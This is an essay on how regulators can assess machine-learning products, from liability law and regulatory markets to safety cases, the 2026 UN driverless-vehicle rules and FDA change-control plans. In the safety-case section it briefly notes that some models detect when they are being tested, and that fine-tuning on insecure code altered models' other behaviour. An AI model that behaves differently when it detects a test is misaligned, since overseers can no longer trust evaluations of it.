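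### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand's building code failed in a different way. Until the early 1990s, detailed rules governed how people built houses. Layton explains in *Regulating the Building Industry* that a performance-based code replaced them on 1 January 1993 to encourage innovation and lower costs. The new code required, for instance, that roofs and outer walls keep out water that could cause undue dampness or damage, but it did not specify how.

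Builders adopted a Mediterranean style with smooth, continuous cladding. Separately, they began framing houses with untreated timber. Many walls also had no cavity behind the cladding to drain water, so rain that got in stayed there, and the frames rotted. According to *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012), people made these choices at different times and for different reasons, and each choice removed a defence that had kept ordinary houses sound. Even those who warned about one change did not foresee the combined effect. In the terms used for learned systems, this was an emergent failure of components that people had judged one at a time.

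Estimates of the number of affected homes range from 22,000 to 89,000. PricewaterhouseCoopers put the cost at NZ$11.3 billion, and Easton's *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience* (2010) mentions estimates as high as NZ$33 billion.

The political scientist Peter May examined the case in a 2003 article on performance-based regulation and "the saga of leaky buildings", and put much of the blame on weak accountability. The old rules had let an inspector check a wall against a drawing. The new system relaxed that control without an equally firm way to hold builders and inspectors to the result. That result was hard to judge at inspection, because a wall that will rot in eight years looks fine on the day. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* also points to weak feedback loops in local authorities and to uncertainty about who should identify and analyse failures.

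Not everyone thinks the reform was a mistake overall. Layton adjusted the repair costs to compare them with the reform's possible benefits, and arrived at a net cost of about NZ$1.4 billion in 1991. A productivity gain of 1.8 per cent a year would have offset it. Zuccollo and Hensen therefore call the evidence of a net loss inconclusive. But the calculation doesn't show whether that gain occurred.

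The government replaced the system in 2004. Zuccollo and Hensen describe the change as a move towards prescription, while Mumford's *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* (2010) describes the new system as still performance-based but more conservative. The two descriptions are compatible, since a code can set a required result and also list approved ways to achieve it. A small builder may welcome such a list, but nobody yet has a list of camera detector designs that experience has shown to be safe.

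### What an injured person has to prove

Liability requires no test before sale, but someone has to win a case. Suppose a driverless car hits a pedestrian because its detector missed them. In an ordinary negligence claim, the pedestrian must prove that the maker failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Both are hard to prove if the developers followed good practice and nobody knows why the detector failed on that image.

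Under European product liability law since 1985, an injured person has had to prove damage, a defect in the product and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. This test is hard to apply to a component with a known error rate. If a pedestrian detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and a good human driver misses one in 500, a court has to decide whether a particular miss reveals a defect or is an error that even an acceptable product would make.

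The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, and a court judging a defect must consider the effect of any ability to go on learning after sale. The maker also remains responsible for defects that arise from software updates under its control. The claimant still has the burden of proof, but the directive eases it in several steps:

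1. If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the maker does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.
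3. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical of such a defect.
4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely.

The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of complexity. A claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too difficult.

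For the pedestrian, the first step may matter most, because it can give an expert the stored images and the model needed to rerun the accident. The second step will be less useful at first, because the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems in products do not apply until August 2028 and a claimant cannot rely on a breach of them before then. The fourth step depends on how national courts interpret "excessively difficult" and "likely", and they have had no cases under the directive yet.

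The directive also keeps a defence from 1985 that fits emergent behaviour well. A maker is not liable if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states may exclude this defence under certain conditions. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made negligence claims about AI easier.

In Britain, under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The victim does not need to prove a defect in the software, which leaves the technical dispute to two companies that can afford experts. This rule applies only to vehicles the government has listed as automated, and none were listed in June 2026, according to Allchorne, Folan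 and McCabe (2026) of the law firm DAC Beachcroft.

### Where liability runs out

In principle, most of New Zealand's homeowners had someone to sue. Builders, architects and local authorities were jointly liable, so an owner could claim the whole loss from any of them. But many of the builders and architects had traded through limited companies that no longer existed. Local authorities ended up paying most of the cost, and the national government later subsidised repairs for owners who gave up their claims against public bodies. Mosley (2025) argues that time limits on claims weakened accountability further.

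A firm that cannot pay for the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it, which the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem. For example, a company with assets of $10 million might sell a product that has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $100,000. It would save money by refusing a $1 million precaution that removed the danger. Compulsory insurance can correct this if the cover is large enough and the insurer can estimate the risk, which is difficult for a new kind of system with no claims history.

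Sometimes nobody can trace a harm to its cause. The truck engines of the 1990s may have shortened thousands of lives, but no family could show that they had caused a relative's death. Harm from interactions between systems raises a similar problem. If cars from three makers brake in response to one another and a fourth car crashes, each maker can show that its own car behaved reasonably. The directive's presumptions help a claimant who can identify a product as the cause, but here the claimant may not know which product to blame.

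Some harms are also too large to compensate. If a company's model helped someone start a pandemic, the company could not pay for the damage, and no payment could compensate the people who died. Bills before the US Congress would make AI developers liable for more kinds of harm, but no law can make a company pay more than it has. Governments have to act before harms on this scale occur, so they need some way to judge safety in advance.

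### Regulators for hire

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2019) proposed that governments should make companies buy that judgement. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, later co-founded Anthropic. Their 2026 article develops the idea. They think governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that industry bodies, which have the knowledge, should not make political choices about acceptable risk.

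In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars, and licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Every car company must hire one of these regulators, but can choose which one and can switch. The private regulator might demand the fleet's driving data and use machine learning to find risky behaviour, or it might write conventional rules and fine companies that break them. Private regulators compete on price and convenience but are not supposed to compete on safety, because any that misses the government's target can lose its licence.

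The obvious objection is capture, because a private regulator depends on the companies it supervises for its income, and the easiest way to win customers is to be lenient. Hadfield and Clark themselves cite two failures of private oversight. Credit rating agencies gave good ratings to bad securities before the 2008 financial crisis, and the US aviation authority relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own work before two 737 MAX aircraft crashed.

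Hadfield and Clark reply that in both cases the government had neglected its own role. The rating agencies had no formal oversight and were protected from liability for their errors, and the aviation authority had too little money to supervise Boeing. In their model, a government would oversee perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and those regulators would have an incentive to expose rivals that cheat. They concede that the model still depends on the political will to withdraw a licence, and that a market for private regulators needs more customers than the two or three companies that may build a particular kind of AI.

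The reply works only if the government can tell a lax regulator from a good one, which it probably can for cars. If a private regulator's clients drove 100 million miles a year at the human death rate, there would be about one death a year on average, and two or more in roughly one year out of four. Two deaths in a year would therefore be weak evidence that the regulator was lax. But the same driving would produce about 77 reported injuries at the human rate, so within a year the government could identify a regulator whose clients caused twice as many.

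Hadfield and Clark's other main example is less convincing. They suggest licences for companies that test whether advanced models could help people make biological weapons. The outcome in this case is an attack that must never happen, so regulators would have no incidents to count. Instead, a panel of experts would decide whether a testing company's work justifies high confidence in a model's safety. That may be sensible, but the panel would be judging methods rather than outcomes, which would remove most of what makes outcome-based regulation attractive.

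California's Senate Bill 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed something close to this idea. It would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers, though certification would have been voluntary, unlike in Hadfield and Clark's scheme. As an incentive, the original bill offered certified developers a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage, much as Scherer had proposed limited liability for certified systems in 2016. This would have made capture more harmful, because people injured by a badly checked model could also have lost their claims. The bill stalled in the state senate that year.

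## Safety management systems and safety cases

A regulator that cannot measure the outcome it wants can still examine how a firm works towards it. Management-based regulation requires a firm to run a process for finding and reducing its own risks, and to open that process to audit. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, classify rules by the stage of a firm's work they address: management-based rules govern planning, prescriptive rules govern the actions that follow, and performance standards govern the results.

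Food safety law has a well-known example, HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points). A firm draws a flow chart of its production and lists what could contaminate the food at each step. It identifies the steps where it can remove or reduce a danger, sets a limit for each, and writes down how it will check the limit and what it will do if a batch fails to meet it. A fish processor might decide that its cold store must stay below 4°C and record the temperature every hour. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes guidance on such limits, but the processor may choose its own if it can justify them scientifically.

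Coglianese and Lazer recommend this approach when firms or their technology vary too much for one technique to suit them all and the regulator cannot measure results well or cheaply. Otherwise, the regulator could prescribe one good technique for all firms or set a performance standard and measure the results. Machine-learning products easily meet the first condition. Driverless cars meet the second mainly before approval, because an authority can count injuries once a large fleet is on the road.

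### Leashes for AI

Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply this reasoning to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They use "guardrail" for a fixed rule and "leash" for a flexible one that keeps a person in charge. They argue that AI has too many uses and changes too fast for fixed rules to work as the main strategy. For example, a ban on using race as an input would not stop a model from discriminating by postcode, and it could stop developers from checking whether the model does so.

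Under Coglianese and Crum's proposal, a company would document what its system is for, list the ways it could fail, and repeat the exercise as problems appear. The law could also require the company to attack its own system during development to find weaknesses, and to let outside auditors see its plans and records. Coglianese and Crum count the AI Act's risk-management duty for high-risk systems as an early example of this approach.

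Coglianese and Crum discuss a 2018 case in which a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman crossing a road at night in Arizona. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not determine whether she was a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else, and the person supervising the car was allegedly watching television on a phone. They suggest that an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more testing at night. That is plausible, though the reviewer would have had to notice that the plan included too little of it.

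They accept that ordinary performance tests can still apply to narrow products. An AI-assisted braking system, for example, can be tested in the same way as any other braking system. Their argument is therefore strongest for general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can list in advance, and weaker for a pedestrian detector.

### What earlier schemes achieved

The evidence from other industries is fairly encouraging but thin. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration’s Final Juice HACCP*, used US illness records from 1998 to 2008 to study the rule that required juice makers to use HACCP. They compared the change in juice-related illnesses with that in a comparison group, and estimated that the rule prevented 462 to 508 illnesses a year. That is a very small share of the 76 million foodborne illnesses a year that US health officials estimated in 1999,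 but juice is a narrow product category, and the rule's benefits compared well with its costs.

The main study on pollution, *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007), examined laws that 14 US states adopted in the 1990s to make factories review their use of toxic chemicals and plan to reduce it. Among some 31,000 factories, those under such laws cut their toxic releases by more than the others and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. This is a little surprising, because the Massachusetts law, for one, requires a firm to write a plan but not to follow it.

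It is unclear how much of this the laws caused. In a review of the book *Leveraging the Private Sector*, Speir reports from Bennear's chapter that the states with planning laws already had lower releases before the laws took effect. These states may also have differed from others in other ways, such as how strictly they enforced older rules. Bennear's 2007 article follows factories over several years, which removes the effect of constant differences between them but not necessarily the effect of trends that had already begun.

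The factories also report the figures themselves. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* found that programmes to improve monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators could verify the reports. A rise in reported releases may therefore reflect more pollution or more honest reporting.

Speir's review also describes research by Robert Kagan on fourteen pulp mills. The mills with the most committed managers produced between a quarter and a third as much water pollution as those whose managers complied reluctantly. So management matters, but commitment is much harder to require by law than a plan. Over time, the industry's largest improvements came from governments tightening pollution limits.

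Planning also achieves little if no step in the process can remove the hazard. According to *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, from the Mercatus Center, a think tank critical of the FDA's seafood rule, the rule did not work for products that people eat raw, and illnesses from oysters in the United States had almost doubled by 2011. The increase does not show that the rule did any harm, but processors of raw oysters have no cooking step to kill the bacteria. A developer is in much the same position if they know that a detector misses some people in wheelchairs but have no reliable way to fix it.

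The National Academies noted in a 2018 report on high-hazard industries that management rules usually operate alongside narrower rules aimed at particular sources of risk. Combining the two seems safer for AI too, since none of these studies concerned software.

### The shuttle and the ambulance

A good process can still produce an unsafe product, so authorities often ask for a safety case as well. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three elements of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test result. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

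Suppose a driverless shuttle carries visitors around a hospital site at 18 km/h, which is 5 metres a second. Part of its safety case might look like this:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | If someone steps into its path, the shuttle stops in time in at least 999 cases out of 1,000 |
| Argument | The shuttle detects people at least 15 metres away and needs 7.5 metres to stop |
| Evidence | Braking tests with a full load, and 3,000 people detected at 15 metres without a miss |

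The shuttle takes half a second to react, during which it travels 2.5 metres. It then slows by 2.5 metres per second every second and stops after another 5² / (2 × 2.5) = 5 metres. By the rule of three, 3,000 detections without a miss support a miss rate of at most one in 1,000.

A reviewer then walks the route and sees that ambulances park beside it. Someone who steps out from behind an ambulance may become visible only 4 metres ahead of the shuttle. The test results are still correct, but they no longer support the claim, because the shuttle needs 7.5 metres to stop. Safety engineers call a doubt like this a defeater. The company could slow the shuttle to 10 km/h beside the ambulances, where it would stop in about 3 metres. The company would need evidence for a new claim, that the shuttle always detects when it is beside them.

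A checklist would have required the company to confirm that it had tested the brakes and the detector, and it could still do so. In a safety case, the company also has to explain why those two results make the shuttle safe on this particular route. Component-based regulation relies on this inference from the parts to the whole. Writing the inference down gives a reviewer a specific claim to challenge, though it does not make the inference valid.

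Checklists have the advantage of reminding people of things they have forgotten. Underwriters Laboratories, a US safety organisation, first published UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, in 2020, with Philip Koopman as its principal author. The standard combines checklists with safety cases by requiring a safety case and listing many hazards and common mistakes that the case must address, but it sets no pass mark for the vehicle. It also requires companies to choose measurements that would show if a claim in the case stopped being true once the product was in use.

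### What has to change for AI

In a traditional safety case, engineers divide the main claim into claims about components, processes and operating conditions. Once they have validated the design, the argument remains largely the same until the next design change or certification. Lee and colleagues, who reviewed 112 studies, argue that this is not enough for AI systems, especially language models and the agents that people build from them. They want several changes:

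- The evidence should concern what the system does, and not only what its designers intended, because developers discover many of a model's abilities after training.
- Where no agreed right answer exists, the case may have to compare the system with whatever it replaces.
- The case should identify the version of the system it covers, and developers should renew the evidence when the model changes.
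- The argument should cover the model together with its instructions, its tools and the people who use it.

The case study is a system that helps a government evaluate tenders. Experts may disagree about which bid is best, so the company might claim only that the system does no worse than the officials who did the work before. This claim is reasonable, but nobody may ever have measured how well those officials did, and if they did badly, the system could meet the claim and still do badly.

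Version changes matter most when one company builds on another's model, because the supplier may update it without notice. Lee and colleagues therefore favour a "dynamic" safety case, whose claims depend on measurements that the company keeps collecting. The hospital shuttle could record how far away it first detects each person. If too many distances fell below 15 metres, the company would have to withdraw the claim until it had found the cause.

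Some of this applies less to the shuttle than to a language model, because the shuttle's detector has frozen weights, its maker decides when to update it, and people can label its images correctly. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that traditional safety cases already deal with probabilities, human operators and gradual changes in use. Behavioural evidence has all the limits of testing, including the problem that some models detect when they are being tested.

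### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in which governments agree on technical rules, adopted two texts on automated driving systems. The texts make safety cases the basis of international rules for driverless vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving.

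One text is UN Regulation No. 185, which applies to type approval and covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. The other is a global technical regulation with similar content. It belongs to a separate agreement whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

The working party that prepared the texts chose this approach deliberately. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria. The statement appears in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), on a website that tracks vehicle regulations. Manufacturers have four main duties, which the law firm Sidley Austin set out from the draft of the global regulation (Sidley's *A New Global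 Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026)):

1. They must run a safety management system that covers development, production and use, with regular internal and external audits.
2. They must write a safety case to show that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk. They also have to define its operational domain, including the places, types of road, speed limits, weather, lighting and traffic it is meant for.
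3. They must test the system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that the test methods are credible. The authority may ask for demonstrations or further tests.
4. They must monitor the vehicles in use, investigate safety-related occurrences, report them to the authority, and use what they learn to revise their analysis of hazards.

Each vehicle must also carry a data recorder whose contents investigators can retrieve in a standard format. The requirements for driving behaviour are general. The system must not cause a collision, must respond to relevant objects and events, and must try to make unavoidable collisions less severe. According to Sidley, the draft contained no quantitative performance requirements and did not mandate any particular technology.

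Safety management systems and safety cases supplement component-based regulation. At the same meeting, the forum amended about 90 existing UN regulations so that they also apply to vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. A driverless shuttle will still need approved brakes and lamps as well as a safety case.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force, although UN News expected it to take effect about a month after the vote. A United Nations (2026) legal notice dated 30 July gives member countries six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do, so it cannot take effect before about 30 January 2027.

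The global technical regulation does not bind anyone directly. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, explains in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each member country is expected to start its own process for bringing the text into national law, but may conclude that it cannot. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly will not copy the text into its regulations. Federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and a duty to avoid unreasonable risk is hard to write in that form. China's representative said in January that its national rules build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

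### How much risk is unreasonable

These rules depend almost entirely on the term "unreasonable risk". According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the central principle of the January draft is that the system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles define a risk as unreasonable if it is greater than that of a competently and carefully driven ordinary vehicle in comparable conditions.

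The comparison is less precise than it sounds, because crash statistics do not show how often careful drivers crash. Britain had the same difficulty with its own "careful and competent" standard. It is also unclear how an authority should add up different harms. If a car had half as many crashes as careful drivers but hit twice as many cyclists, one authority could reasonably approve it and another refuse.

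The forum's experts are still writing a guidance document to help authorities reach similar decisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the draft explains how to structure a safety case and gives templates for reports, with thresholds for which occurrences count as critical. GlobalAutoRegs says the document introduces no new obligations, but these thresholds will largely determine what authorities hear about. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists March 2027 for possible adoption, which could be several weeks after Regulation No. 185 takes effect.

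Industry is trying to influence the draft's wording. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from May, would treat a performance problem found in use as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity showed that it was one. The factors listed in the draft would then be examples to consider and would not be enough by themselves to establish such a risk. This is sensible in principle, since late braking doesn't always endanger the public. But the manufacturer usually has the data for the analysis, so the change would give its judgement more weight.

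Whom the car must protect is still partly undecided. In May an expert from the group Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of other road users. The draft already described the behaviour of animals in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The experts agreed to discuss the proposal again in July.

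### Safe because it had always flown

The best-known failure of a safety case concerned the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct. The Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before, and it should have identified this danger.

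Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. It found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case largely as paperwork. When BAE Systems handed over its part of the work, more than 40 per cent of the hazards were still marked "open" and more than 30 per cent "unclassified". The review proposed keeping safety cases but making them shorter, having people who know the aircraft write them, and renaming them "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong.

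Coglianese and Crum also worry that firms can satisfy management-based rules by going "through the motions". They propose regular auditing, which would probably have helped with the Nimrod, where an auditor could have found the problem just by counting the open hazards. Auditing helps less when a safety case is long and tidy but its argument is wrong.

Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and discount evidence that it isn't. She thought engineers should instead try to show how the system could become dangerous. She also noted that hardly anyone had compared safety cases with other forms of regulation to see which worked better.

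Supporters can reply that defeaters are a way to do what Leveson wants. A company can require every safety case to record the doubts people raised and how the company answered them, and can pay a separate team to argue that the product is unsafe. The reviewer who noticed the ambulances was doing this. But it works only if such people have time, access and no reason to fear for their careers. Bias also affects the alternatives, since a manufacturer chooses which test results to submit under any system. Supporters have no good reply yet to the lack of comparative evidence.

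### Who can judge the argument

A safety case is useful to an authority only if the authority's staff can find any weak step in its argument, and food regulators have struggled to check much simpler plans. In the early years of HACCP, the FDA could visit fish processors only once a year and usually checked a single product line. In about half of the visits, that line was not running, so inspectors could check only paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most fish processors' plans still did not comply with it.

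More visits alone were not enough. The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors in meat plants all the time, but they were used to examining carcasses by sight and smell. Government auditors reported in 2002 that the department lacked the expertise to judge the new plans, according to Coglianese and Lazer.

Driverless vehicles are technically harder to assess than chemical sites, but far fewer companies make them. The US rule on managing chemical hazards covers more than 25,000 sites, while an authority might receive only a handful of safety cases for driverless cars in a year, so it could study each one closely. It would still have to compete with the industry to hire people who understand neural networks.

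Countries that apply Regulation No. 185 will generally accept one another's approvals, so each authority's competence matters beyond its own borders. In January, Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirements for approval authorities also applied to an authority that merely receives an approval from abroad. The British representative answered that they applied only to the authority that grants it (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). This spares small countries from employing their own specialists, but it also means that one lenient authority could let a poorly examined car onto roads in many countries.

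### Checking the case against the road

The remaining objection is that the company judges its own risks. Coglianese and Lazer accept this drawback in order to use the company's knowledge. An engineer who knows the product can find a hazard that no inspector would notice, but the company can then leave that hazard out of its plan without the inspector noticing, and is more likely to do so if it would be expensive to fix. Outside auditors reduce the problem, but they may be lenient because the company pays them.

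An authority can use in-service monitoring to test the company's judgement. Suppose a safety case claims at most one injury per 2 million kilometres, and the fleet drives 5 million kilometres in its first year. The authority should expect at most 2.5 injuries. If there were eight, the claim would almost certainly be wrong, because a fleet that met it would have eight or more injuries in fewer than one year in 200.

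Monitoring reveals injuries much better than it reveals near misses. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian usually has no record of one, and if the person steps back in time, the car's software registers no reportable event. To find such cases, the company has to save samples of ordinary driving and have people, or a different and slower model, check them for what the detector missed. A rule that requires reports only of collisions and sudden stops would give companies little reason to do this.

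Incident reports are hard to compare between companies, because a company that reports many incidents may have dangerous cars or a good monitoring system. Authorities can check some reports against data recorders, police records and insurance claims, but these sources mostly cover events that caused damage.

Someone must also act quickly on what monitoring finds. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed that the next version of the UN rules require an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists this among possible amendments, along with more uniform rules for auditing safety management. If a maker finds that its detector misses people in heavy rain, it may have to stop thousands of cars the same day and later install a corrected model that the authority has never examined.

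## Approvals that allow for change

The last assumption behind component-based regulation is that a product stays as it was when approved. This no longer holds once a maker installs a retrained detector. Some models also keep learning in use, so their weights change without anyone choosing each update. Even if its weights stay the same, a model can become less safe when the patients, cameras or roads around it change.

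Medical devices are the best example of how an authority can handle change after approval, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked on the problem since 2019. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. Makers generally have to apply again for significant changes.

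### The same model in a different hospital

A change in the surroundings is the easiest kind to overlook, because nobody alters the product. Suppose a program flags 90 per cent of patients who have a disease and 5 per cent of those who do not. In a clinic where 100 of every 1,000 patients are ill, it flags 90 ill people and 45 healthy ones, so two-thirds of its flags are right. In a screening programme where 10 of every 1,000 are ill, it flags 9 ill people and about 50 healthy ones, so only about 15 per cent of its flags are right. The weights and both error rates are the same in both settings, but a doctor who trusts the flags equally in each will be wrong about a much larger share of flagged patients in the screening programme.

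Distribution shift can also change the error rates. In April 2020 the University of Michigan hospital switched off a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because Covid-19 had changed the hospital's mix of patients and the program was raising too many false alarms. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong et al., 2021) found that alerts from the same program rose by 43 per cent in the first weeks of the pandemic, although the hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients.

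A model that learns in use might adapt to such a shift, but it can also learn the wrong thing. If the sepsis program warns early and doctors treat the patient in time, the patient may never develop sepsis. A program that learned from this record would count its warning as a false alarm and be less likely to warn about similar patients. The network that rated asthma patients as low-risk made much the same mistake.

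### Locked or adaptive

Device regulators call a model locked if its weights stay fixed in use and adaptive if they change. Boris Babic and colleagues described the regulators' dilemma in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (2019). If regulators approve only the version they have examined, the model cannot improve with experience and gradually becomes out of date. If they let the model change freely, the approval soon covers a product nobody has examined.

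Babic and colleagues wanted regulators to concentrate on continuous monitoring and rely less on plans for future changes. Under their proposal, regulators would check whether a model remains reliable on new data and treats similar patients similarly. This approach deals with all three kinds of change, since monitoring can reveal a decline whatever its cause, but it depends on good data from use, which are often missing. The FDA and Congress instead put most of their effort into plans and treated monitoring as a supplement.

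### A plan approved with the device

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP), approved with a medical device, sets out later changes that the maker may carry out without a new application, provided they are consistent with the plan and the device keeps its intended use. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019 and authorised the first such plans as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress gave these plans an explicit legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the law on medical devices.

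The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency issued in August of that year. It is not binding, but it describes what the FDA expects to see. A plan has three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change. The maker states whether software or people will carry it out, whether it will apply to every device or only at certain hospitals, and how often to expect updates.
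2. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and install it. It includes the pass marks for each test, the way the maker will inform users, and a procedure for returning to the previous version.
3. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and explains how the tests will control the risks.

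*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) emphasises that the maker must then follow the plan exactly. Departing from it generally makes the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can ask a court to have it seized. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new application.

Plans mostly suit updates by the maker. The FDA will also consider plans under which a model updates itself, and suggests that makers limit how far such a model may change. Plans are less suited to changes in the device's surroundings, because no one is modifying the device. The protocol can include monitoring and conditions that trigger retraining, and *From Bench to Bedside* notes that separate draft guidance from 2025 covers plans for detecting drift in the data.

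### A permitted update and an excluded one

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the previous edition, gives the example of an intensive-care program that analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the maker to retrain the program on more data to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity, the share of real episodes it detects, stays within a stated margin of the original device's.

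The FDA does not specify the figures, so suppose the original detects 90 per cent of episodes and the margin is 2 percentage points. A retrained version detects 90 per cent of 400 test episodes. With so few episodes, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 87 to 93 per cent. The maker cannot rule out a loss of more than 2 points, so it is not allowed to install the update. If the version detects 90 per cent of 1,000 episodes instead, the range narrows to between 88.1 and 91.9 per cent, and the update passes, provided false alarms have clearly fallen.

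In the excluded case, the maker retrains the program, notices that it can now also predict instability before it begins, and wants to sell it for that purpose. This needs a new application because the plan neither mentions prediction nor includes a way to test it. The FDA draws the line in similar places in its other examples.

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
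| Skin lesion program for doctors | Use on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum standard | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Program that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition, at certain sites | The same retraining, if the maker judges the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |
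| Program that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Better detection of misplaced tubes, and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

In the intensive-care example, the maker compares each new version with the original device, which prevents a gradual decline. If the maker compared each version only with the one before, five updates that each lost 2 percentage points would all pass, even though together they reduced sensitivity from 90 to 80 per cent.

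A maker could also pass by trying many times. Suppose a version that is slightly too weak has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the maker tries 20 such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. If every version is tested on the same cases, the developers may also start to tailor the model to those cases. Brown and Szewczyk therefore include test sets hidden from developers in their list of what a good protocol contains, but a plan should also limit the number of attempts.

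Makers have used these plans in practice. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The new version had to meet the original's targets for overall accuracy, and the developers also checked that it did no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. The overall targets rule out a gradual decline, but the subgroup check is weaker because small losses could in principle add up over several updates.

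A plan can include tests only for properties that somebody thought of. Retraining can change other behaviour too, as it did in language models fine-tuned on insecure code. This risk is modest for an alarm with one task and much greater for a model that answers questions in ordinary language.

### Few devices have a plan

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that only 43 of them, or 5.4 per cent, had a predetermined change control plan.

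The researchers also found that a list of changes was reported for 90 per cent of the plans, a protocol for 83 per cent, a way of notifying users for 74 per cent and an impact assessment for 72 per cent. Among plans with a notification method, 70 per cent relied on changes to the label or instructions and 30 per cent on contacting users directly. A doctor who rarely rereads the instructions could easily miss a change in how the program behaves.

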